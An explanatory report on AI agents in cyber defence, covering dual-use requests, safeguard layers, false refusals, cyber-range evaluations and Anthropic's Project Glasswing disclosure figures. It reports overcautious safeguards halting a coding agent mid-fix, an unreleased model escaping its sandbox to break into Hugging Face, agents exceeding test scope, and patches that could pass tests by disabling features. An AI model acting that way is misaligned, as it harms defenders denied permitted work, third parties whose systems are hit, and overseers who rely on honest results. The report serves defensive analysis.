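# AI agents for cyber defence and the dual-use problem

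## Why defenders need attackers' techniques

Cyber defence means protecting computer systems and their data from people who have no right to use them. Much of it is finding vulnerabilities, flaws in software or its configuration that someone could use to break security, before attackers do. Most of the rest is incident response, which means detecting, containing, investigating and repairing break-ins. Companies and governments now give parts of both jobs to AI agents, language models that use software tools and take many steps on their own. The newest can work for hours or even days at a stretch, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

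A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes AI systems that can find vulnerabilities at scale, reason about whether anyone could exploit them, and write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. These abilities are useful to both attackers and defenders. A request whose answer would help both is called dual-use, and such requests are common in security work. Companies that sell models try to make them refuse dangerous requests, so they have to decide which security requests count as dangerous. That is hard to judge without knowing what defenders do.

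### From suspected flaw to checked fix

Work on a vulnerability has five steps. Someone finds the flaw, confirms that it is real, ranks it against other flaws, fixes it and checks the fix.

Finding vulnerabilities starts with reading code or probing a running system. The 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes how testers list the machines and services on a network and compare them with databases of known vulnerabilities, much as an intruder surveying a target would. Some of those databases include instructions or code for exploiting the flaws they list.

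AI has made this first step cheap. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly sessions in which teams from nine public bodies ran AI models over the government's published code. The teams produced 407 findings, including critical weaknesses, for £13,000 in model usage over a month.

A suspected vulnerability still has to be verified. Stephen Sims, writing for the security training organization SANS Institute, warns that an AI-generated report can sound polished, carry a severity rating and even include a plausible proof of concept (a minimal exploit meant to show that a vulnerability is real) when the bug does not exist in the system as installed. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group. He argues that it is almost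 impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. The flaw may be impractical for an attacker to reach, depend on a rare configuration, or not allow what the developers fear. Researchers therefore build a controlled attack to test it.

NCC Group sells this kind of testing and has an interest in the argument, but NIST took the same view long before language models were useful for such testing. It said that scanners check only for the possible existence of a vulnerability, and testers confirm it by exploiting it. The British exercise gives some support to Anley's "almost". One team there ran each code repository through a chain of six AI stages that challenged one another's conclusions, and in one case an agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. Careful reading can therefore rule out some dangers, though confirming that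 one is real usually requires trying to exploit it.

Defenders also need attack material to rank flaws, because a flaw's urgency depends on how far somebody could get with it. Many exploits give a tester less than full control of a system, and NIST advises further testing in such cases to learn what information an intruder could read, change or remove. Another British team had its models combine separate findings into attack paths, since two minor weaknesses can add up to a serious one. A small team may have a narrower question. In the angry blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), techtipsy, a product engineer, wants to know whether a published proof of concept for a well-known flaw could be adapted to work against their own services, which would make the repair urgent.

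Fixing a vulnerability is the step that looks least like an attack, but the programmer still has to understand the exploit well enough to close the whole attack route, not just the one example in the bug report. *Frontier AI*, guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, tells organizations to fix root causes and whole classes of vulnerability instead of making one-off repairs.

The defender then runs the proof of concept again, along with variations on it, to check that they all fail on the repaired version. This means keeping a working exploit until the end of the job, and exploits are valuable. According to RUSI, buyers pay from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million for one that works on a previously unknown browser flaw. A proof of concept that leaks before users have installed the fix also gives criminals a head start.

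### Working through a break-in

When prevention fails, defenders move on to incident handling, which NIST's *Incident Response* page divides into detecting, responding and recovering. Responding covers two rather different tasks, containing the intruder and reconstructing what they did.

To detect an attack, defenders compare activity on their systems with the traces that known attacks leave. They need samples of malicious software and fraudulent emails to write detection rules, and they need to imitate attacks to test those rules. To contain an intruder, they cut off the machines and accounts the intruder controls, along with the outside servers that send commands to those machines. Taking the malicious program apart is often the quickest way to find those servers.

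Reconstructing an attack mostly means reading logs to establish how the intruder got in, what they touched and whether they took any data. These logs are full of material from the attack itself. According to the SANS Institute, the logs from a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, held real attack commands, exploit payloads and traces of the channel used to steer the attack, and the leading commercial models refused to process them. Repair then means removing whatever the intruder left behind, restoring systems from copies known to be clean, and closing the flaw that let the intruder in, which leads back to the five steps above.

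A defender who tests a vulnerability may need a model to write a new exploit, which could be misused. An investigator mostly needs a model to explain an exploit that somebody has already used. The investigator's request seems less risky, at least where the technique is already in circulation, but a safeguard that filters for attack code will detect it in both requests.

### Intent, permission and effect

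If defenders and attackers use the same techniques, we have to distinguish them by their intent, by whether the system's owner gave permission, or by the effect on the target. People tend to treat these criteria as one, but someone can mean well and still lack permission or cause damage.

Five different people could give a model the code of an online shop's login page and ask it, in exactly the same words, to find a way in without a password and show that it works. One might be the shop's own programmer, trying this on a private copy that no customer uses. Another might be a hired tester who has good intent and full permission under a signed contract, but who runs the result against the live shop on its busiest day and knocks it offline. A worried customer might try it with good intent and harm nothing, but without permission. An employee whose job includes such tests might plan to sell the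 result. The fifth might be a thief who has obtained the code.

OpenAI gives a simpler example. The request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone who wants to repair the software or someone who wants to break into it, and the word "my" doesn't show which, since anyone can type it.

Professional testers deal with these uncertainties through procedure. Under the NIST guide, management approves a test and documents the approval before it begins. The parties also agree on a scope, meaning the systems the testers may test and the actions they may take. Testers following the guide also verify that the public internet addresses on the approved list belong to the organization. To limit a test's effects, an owner can forbid certain tools or restrict testing to certain hours, and a test can have a set point at which it stops because the next action would cause damage.

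The guide also covers testers who try to walk into a building, and advises making sure that security guards know how to verify that a tester is genuine, for example through a contact person or documents. A guard can phone someone to check, but a model often has only the conversation to go on. A claim to have permission is the weakest kind of authorization signal (evidence that a person may do a given task on a given system), because it takes no effort to make.

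### The layers of safeguards

Whether a commercial model helps with a security request depends on several layers, which a developer can combine:

- **Refusal training.** The developer trains the model to decline certain requests. OpenAI gives stealing credentials as an example of a clearly malicious one.
- **Safety classifiers.** A separate automated system screens what goes into the model or what comes out, and can block it even when the model itself would have answered.
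- **Account checks.** The developer verifies who a user is and what work the user does, and then relaxes some restrictions. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program both work this way.
- **Monitoring after the fact.** The developer reviews records of use, looks for patterns that no single request would show, and can suspend an account.

Refusal training and classifiers work mainly on text, so their decisions can't account for what the text leaves out. An account check adds a name and perhaps an employer, which is some evidence of intent but poor evidence of permission, since even a verified professional at a respectable firm has no right to test a bank's systems without the bank's permission. Later review has the best chance of catching a harmful effect, but the harm may already be done by then.

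Most of this also depends on the developer running the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it privately. Only the refusal training then remains, and users can remove it. *The safety penalty* (2026), an opinion piece from Cisco Talos, the network company's security research arm, asserts that state-sponsored attackers banned by providers moved to self-hosted models. It names no groups, so it is hard to tell how common this is.

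The layers can also produce partial answers. Security professionals quoted by InternetUA complain that even verified users who send the same request on different days may get a full answer, a cautiously shortened one or none.

### Two kinds of error

Safeguards that refuse or block requests can make two kinds of error. They can stop a legitimate request, which is a false refusal, or let through a request whose sender uses the answer to do damage, which is a missed harmful request. Refusal calibration, the choice of where refusal begins, trades one error against the other because a stricter setting stops more attackers but also more defenders.

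Suppose a model receives 10,000 security requests, 100 of them from attackers. A filter that blocks 95% of the attackers' requests and 5% of the defenders' would stop 95 harmful requests and 495 legitimate ones. About five of every six blocks would be false refusals, simply because defenders greatly outnumber attackers, and five harmful requests would still get through. If an attacker and a defender send identical text, a filter that uses only the text cannot tell them apart. Account checks are meant to provide the other information it needs.

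When a model fails to catch a harmful request, the person hurt is the target's owner, who usually has no connection to the model or its user. A false refusal forces a defender to do the work by hand, and Cisco Talos stresses that time lost this way during a live incident cannot be recovered. Talos also argues that attackers avoid this delay because they can choose a model that does not refuse.

The strength of that argument depends on how capable unrestricted models are. If they are nearly as capable as guarded ones, refusals burden defenders and barely slow attackers. Talos thinks open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. Where a guarded model is still clearly better, refusals deny attackers something useful, but false refusals also deny it to defenders. Few people in this dispute want no safeguards at all. Talos wants organizations to control their own, and the researchers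 in InternetUA's report ask for wider access for verified teams, clearer rules on what is allowed, and action against specific abuses instead of bans on whole categories of request.

### When the model acts

So far the model has mostly been answering questions. A person who gets a dangerous answer still has to decide what to do with it. An agent connected to live systems carries out the steps itself, which changes both kinds of error.

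An agent can exceed its scope without anyone asking it to. One instruction may lead to hundreds of actions, and the agent chooses many of its targets from what it discovers along the way. A password found on an approved machine may also unlock one that belongs to somebody else. Human testers can be tempted to go too far as well, which is one reason for written rules and agreed stopping points, but an agent can exceed its scope before anybody is looking. The Hugging Face break-in was an extreme case. According to Cisco Talos, the intruder was an unreleased OpenAI model that escaped from its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, during an exercise for which the testers had deliberately removed its guardrails. The testers were entitled to run the exercise and intended no harm, but it affected another company's working systems.

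Unlike a chatbot declining a question, an agent that refuses may also leave a job half finished. The engineer who writes as techtipsy asked Claude Code, a coding agent, to look for easy security improvements in the engineer's own product. It found a simple oversight that needed a one-line fix, and the engineer told it to go ahead. The safeguards cut it off before it had finished, so the flaw had been described but not fixed.

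In that case a person could finish the job with one line of code. If the same interruption came halfway through containing an intruder, it could leave some of the stolen accounts locked, others open, and the intruder aware of being detected. Reading a log can also trigger an interruption, because it brings the attacker's commands into the agent's input, where a classifier may block them even if the defender's instruction was innocent.

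## What current models can do in attack and defence tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models before and after release. It measures how well agents can attack a company by having them try to break into simulated company networks. On 1 December 2026, it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the hardest of these networks in every run that finished. It is harder to say how good the same models are at stopping an attack, because tests of defensive work come from many organizations and measure quite different things.

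### How a cyber range works

AISI calls its simulated networks cyber ranges. Capture-the-flag challenges are simpler tests in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They test skills in isolation, while a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In a range, the model has to combine those steps.

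Experts build a range by setting up a network of machines and services with a chain of vulnerabilities, so that exploiting each one opens the way to the next. The model starts with access to the network and has to do the rest without human help. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one range, The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines in four sections and a chain of 32 steps. AISI thinks the chain would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The goal is to take sensitive data from a protected internal database.

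The 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), so a run that stalls still earns credit for how far it got. A model can succeed once and get stuck the next time on the same network, so AISI repeats the test, often ten times, and reports the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that reached the end. The average can be misleading because one hard step can take more skill than ten easy ones.

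Each run also has a budget of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI allows up to 100 million per run on The Last Ones. A record that long does not fit in a model's working memory, so software around the model condenses it during the run. The same software gives the model a standard set of security tools. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in April 2026, its results were still improving as it reached the token limit. A score therefore depends on the budget and software as well as the model, and an attacker with more money might get further.

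### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest range, Zero Energy. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The network belongs to a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research systems. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the network's protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a workstation reserved for administrators, and endpoint protection (software on each machine that looks for and blocks malicious activity).

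Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted way in, so there was no intended solution and no fixed list of steps to count. According to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose was to test whether a model could find and exploit a route by itself in a network whose design had passed a security review. The models' only goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section, and each run either succeeded or failed.

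Both Astra models reached the goal in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, after an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed every time, though Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) relays AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Twelve successes do not prove that a model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve runs about 5% of the time. But the gap between the Astra models and Sol is too wide to be luck.

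The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. That is fewer tokens than AISI allowed on The Last Ones, a much easier network. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Headlines mostly cited GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared that run with the five months people spent building the range, which is a different task from completing it.

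AISI was most struck that the models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level in the company's risk framework.

Endpoint protection ran automatically, but nobody watched the network, and no person or AI system responded to alarms. The runs therefore cannot show whether defenders would have noticed the models. On a monitored network, defenders would have had 15 hours to detect the intruder and cut off its access.

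A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach internal systems from the beginning. They had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started as if an attacker already had a foothold. The runs are therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from a foothold, but weaker evidence that they can gain one. AISI plans to test these two abilities separately in the next version of the range.

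Zorz lists further differences from a real company. AISI had turned off one of Windows' own protections because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the machines lacked any security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that large organizations tend to accumulate. It is unclear whether the small size made the attack easier or harder, because a small network offers an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search.

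AISI asks readers to treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget, better software or a human steering the agent could all improve them. That is fair for this network, but the results don't establish a minimum success rate against real companies. A company with a good security team might stop runs that succeeded here.

AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the tested versions differ from those the public can use. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of attempts to get round the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are per request, and a network attack takes many requests, so they don't show how likely an attack is to succeed. The NCSC still took the result seriously, writing in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes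 the risk calculus for all organisations".

### From April to December 2026

Until April 2026 no model had finished The Last Ones. The table shows how AISI's results changed after that.

| Reported | Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
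| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The difference between three successes and six on The Last Ones is small enough to be luck. Mythos Preview's progress on Cooling Tower is more convincing. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes that range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April version got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never finished, while the newer version was the first model to complete the range. AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot quantify the difference, so the table does not give a rate of progress.

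AISI measures the rate of progress using its collection of shorter tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and timed real experts on more than a third of them. It then calculates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Six months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the faster trend.

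By then the collection had few tasks that were still hard for models. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a task length. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to "hold for a lot longer", but models solved it the first time AISI used it.

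In July 2026 AISI also compared open-weight models with the best closed ones. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it had tested, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out less than seven months earlier. Across all its tests, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Cisco Talos's argument that refusals hardly slow attackers depends on this lag. If the same lag held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, an open-weight model would match it between March and June 2027. But AISI warns that its comparison does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps in capability.

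A full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model, so an attacker could afford about 70 failed DeepSeek runs for the price of one run with Opus 4.5.

### Harder targets and known answers

GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on Zero Energy but failed most of another set of attack challenges. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, worked with OpenAI on the set, which has 226 challenges built on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%), while the hardest tier remained unsolved. Sol's result shows that a model that fails every run on a range can still complete a fair number of attacks elsewhere.

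Scores can also be too high because the model has already seen the answers, a problem researchers call contamination. Descriptions of old vulnerabilities, and often exploits for them, are widely available online, and a model may have read them during training. *GPT-6 Astra*, from the Italian technology site noze, cites OpenAI's own results, in which the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, but 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Memorisation could explain much of the drop, but so could harder flaws in the new version, and the two causes cannot be separated from these scores alone.

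Tests that describe the flaw in advance have a similar problem. One level of CyberGym, a widely used benchmark, asks models to reproduce known vulnerabilities from descriptions. depthfirst's *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026) reported in August that the best models could solve nearly all of this level, and that it does not measure whether a model can discover an unknown flaw or avoid false alarms while searching a whole program. depthfirst was announcing its own benchmark, but the criticism is sound, because a defender who already has an accurate description of the flaw does not need to search for it.

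The software around the model can matter as much as the model. In September 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished (Constantin, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, 2026). Adding a cheap piece of software then closed the gap. An older collection of tests, *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), found that a good match between model and software changed results by up to 2.6 times in contests where each side attacks and defends. A ranking of models without added software can therefore badly underestimate what a skilled user can do with the weaker ones.

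Researchers also have to reset the target after each run. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model that used what another model had already done to the target, which saved time and money. RAND was concerned about companies that only partly repair their systems after a break-in. In a test, the second model would get credit for the first one's work.

### Repairing software

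DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that combined language models with older program analysis tools and ran without human help. The organizers had inserted flaws into widely used open-source software. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 of these flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. These are combined totals, so they overstate what any one system achieved. The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not inserted, and supplied 11 patches for real flaws. These results are better evidence of usefulness because no answer key existed.

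*BountyBench* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows a more direct comparison of attack and defence. It uses 25 real software systems and 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards to outside researchers. Agents were given three separate tasks: find a flaw without being told where it is, exploit a flaw from a description, and patch a flaw from a description. Each agent had up to three attempts.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, running the company's o3 model, found 12.5% of the flaws, exploited 47.5% and patched 90%. The best exploitation score was 67.5%, from an agent the researchers built around Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The commercial coding agents were clearly better at patching than at exploiting, while the researchers' own agents were more even. These results are only limited encouragement for defenders, because in both tasks somebody else had already found the flaw. Finding flaws was by far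 the hardest part, and both attackers and defenders need to do it. The models are also well over a year old, which is a long time in this field.

Newer tests also score both attack and defence. Vals AI describes CyberBench, in which an agent must write a working proof of concept for a flaw and then a patch that blocks it without breaking the program's normal behaviour. Most of its tasks involve crashes caused by memory errors in open-source projects, so good results would be little evidence of how an agent handles web applications, login systems or break-ins. Turing, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, has a broader set called CyberStrike. Of its 200 tasks, 68 are attacks and 120 are defensive engineering, including 48 on tightening access controls and 40 on reviewing and patching web applications.

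A maintainer may still reject a patch that passes such a test. A program can check that the known exploit no longer works and that the existing tests still pass, but an agent could meet both conditions by disabling a feature the tests do not cover, or by blocking only the exact input in the proof of concept. The maintainer has to consider the people who use that feature and those who will have to understand the code years later, and may also prefer to fix the problem in a different place. BountyBench's 90% is therefore best read as an upper limit on useful patches. Maintainers judge patches only when they reach real projects, where fixes already lag well behind the discovery of vulnerabilities.

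### Investigating logs and malware

An April 2026 test of log investigation gave much worse results for defenders. Simbian, a company that sells AI systems for security teams, tested whether models could hunt for an attack in raw Windows logs. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* describes how the company built the test from 106 real attack procedures, which a simulator mixed into databases of 75,000 to 135,000 log records. The agent had to give the exact time of each malicious event.

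According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, the model received a briefing on the threat but no hints about where to look, and it could query the database only 50 times. It did not know how many malicious events there were. This is much closer to an investigator's job than a quiz about attack techniques is. A model may explain how a piece of malware behaves and still fail to pick it out from thousands of records of administrators doing ordinary work.

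None of the 11 AI models tested on Simbian's cyber defence benchmark passed (Williams, 2026). In the best result reported in detail, Claude Opus 4.6 found on average 46% of the evidence for each attacker tactic, such as stealing passwords or moving to another machine (TechIntelPro, 2026). It found three times as much evidence as Google's Gemini 3 Flash, at roughly 100 times the cost. Every model missed some categories of attack entirely.

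Simbian has a commercial interest in this result, since it says its own product reaches 95% accuracy in use. It also chose the pass mark and the 50-query limit. An agent with more queries or better tools might do much better, as added software helped the weaker models in Booz Allen's attack test. The models tested also predate both Mythos Preview and Astra. The test shows that general-purpose models with little support were poor at this work in spring 2026, but it doesn't show how much newer models have improved.

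Malware analysis gets even less attention. Only 12 of CyberStrike's 200 tasks cover forensics and incident response, and eight of those are about analysing and detecting malware. A model could fail all eight and lose only four percentage points from its overall score. An organization choosing a model to analyse malware would do better to look at the results on those eight tasks separately, though eight is too few to tell two good models apart.

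### Attack scores against defence scores

Opus 4.6 has been tested on both attack and defence, but the percentages are not comparable. It completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps (50%) on The Last Ones, which AISI presented as second place in a fast-moving field. It found 46% of the evidence in Simbian's test, which Simbian presented as a failure. An attacker who gets through half the steps has not reached the database, while a defender who finds half the evidence may well have caught the intruder. However, the missing evidence may include the one machine that the intruder still controls.

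BountyBench avoids some of this by testing exploitation and patching on the same flaws, and the commercial agents did better on defence there. AISI's December results include no comparable test of Astra's defensive work. They show that attack ability has risen a great deal since BountyBench, but not whether patching or investigation has improved as quickly. RAND objects that testing attack alone leaves out how AI helps defenders, and calls for test environments with active defenders. AISI said in April that it wanted ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy added stronger protections, but not yet a team responding to attacks.

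Reports from outside the laboratory are mixed. By September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months with no comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Two months later, the NCSC saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but none used new weaknesses, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency thought that AI was mainly making attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. These attackers did nothing like the original research that AISI saw on Zero Energy, and organizations with good basic security could still stop many of them.

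Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, still expects attackers to gain more from AI, mainly because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. A defender's agent that wrongly locks hospital staff out of their accounts causes an emergency, whereas an attacker's agent that fails on nine networks only wastes some tokens. Two models with equal technical skill could therefore differ greatly in usefulness. To measure this difference, a cyber range would need a defending agent and simulated staff trying to do their jobs, and the score would have to count both the intruders the agent stops and the work it interrupts.

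## Project Glasswing and the gap between finding and fixing flaws

If attackers gain more from AI because defenders cannot use it as freely, one remedy is to give defenders a new model first. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected organizations to search their software for vulnerabilities. The search produced suspected flaws much faster than people could check or repair them. By November, Anthropic had listed 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source software alone and knew of patches for 629.

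### Who received the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, gives the company's reasons. Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that others would soon have similar models. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, so it planned to refine them on a less risky model first.

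One of its examples was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Both flaws had patches by the time of the announcement.

Eleven organizations joined Anthropic as launch partners. Seven were large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco). The others were two security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million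 tokens of output. It also donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software. Anyone can read and reuse the code of such software, and volunteers often maintain it.

The terms for sharing results were loose. Partners would share information and good practice "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and any fixes it could disclose. A partner could therefore fix its own products without telling the public what the model had found in them.

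In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new group included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and every new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. Anthropic chose organizations whose software many others rely on. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October it moved the existing members into one of the new access tiers of its Cyber Verification Program.

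### From a suspected flaw to a patch

Besides supplying its models to partners, Anthropic uses them to scan open-source projects itself. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German comparison of the published figures, points out that this scanning is the only part of Project Glasswing that outsiders can measure. Anthropic (2026) describes on its public dashboard how a finding moves from the model to a patch.

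Every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a model produces goes on a list of candidates before any person has checked it. Anthropic passes some of these to one of six outside security firms, prioritising the candidates that look most severe. The firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and rates its severity. If it is real, someone checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report for the project's maintainers.

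Anthropic sends other findings straight to the maintainers rather than through the outside firms. Some maintainers have asked to receive all findings without waiting for a human to check them.

The maintainers then have to decide whether they agree and, if they do, write and release a fix. Anthropic follows coordinated disclosure, reporting flaws privately and publishing details later. It usually publishes 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch is released if that comes sooner. The wait after a patch gives users time to install it, since it protects only those who have.

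The table shows how far findings had progressed by two dates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the terms. A post on Openwall's security mailing list (2026) preserves the May totals for reports and patches, and explains that Anthropic uses "disclosed" to mean reported to maintainers, not made public.

| Stage | What Anthropic counts | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
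| Candidates | Everything the models flagged, before any human check | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | Candidates a person has assessed, nearly always at an outside firm | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | Reviewed candidates judged to be real | 1,587 (same restriction) | 6,009 |
| Reported | Findings sent to maintainers by either route | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | The part of the row above that skipped the firms | 1,129 | 3,225 |
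| Patched | Reported flaws for which Anthropic knows of a released fix | 97 | 629 |

The outside firms are the main filter for false positives. By November they had rejected 367 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, which gives Anthropic its true positive rate of 94.2%. That rate doesn't cover the 63% of reports that went straight to maintainers, who have to filter those themselves.

The firms also apply a fairly generous test, counting any real bug as a true positive even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainers see no reason to fix it, for example because no attacker could normally reach that code. Anthropic acknowledges these limits and calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

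Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update with the same main title as the launch announcement, reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software in the first month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 400 of these. The total is the most quoted figure from that month, but it is not in the table. Anthropic did not say how many of the vulnerabilities the partners had fixed or how they had checked them, so the total cannot be compared with the open-source counts.

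The update also mixes figures for all flaws with figures for severe ones, which may be why Shostack + Friends Blog's *Vulnerability Finding* calls its numbers "hard to make sense of". Anthropic had reported 530 open-source flaws that it classed as high or critical, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. The table's totals of 1,596 reports and 97 patches include these.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Most reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people fixing the flaws were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

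By November the early reports were well past 90 days, but the share of reported flaws that had been patched had risen only from 6% to 12%. The number without a known patch had nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Many of these reports were recent, so maintainers may yet fix the flaws, but the time limit was clearly not the main obstacle.

A second backlog has built up inside Anthropic. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the remaining 4,147 are duplicates of other findings. Anthropic says many others are real bugs it has not had the capacity to report.

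### VulnCheck's count

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, published a much harsher assessment on 9 November, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Patrick Garrity, who wrote it, counted entries in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report.

An entry begins as little more than a date and a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the full details of the flaw. Nobody can recover the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. This lets Anthropic put a finding on record without telling attackers where the flaw is.

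The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Garrity set aside 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, which left 5,276, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic had marked 217 of these as fixed, had reported another 4,866 that had no recorded fix, and had yet to report 193.

The fixed and reported entries add up to 5,083, almost exactly Anthropic's total of 5,087 reports. VulnCheck and Anthropic disagree about how many of those flaws now have a patch, which Cornelißen attributes to different definitions. Anthropic's dashboard figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The ledger lists only 217 of those flaws as fixed, so 629 is the better figure for the number of existing patches.

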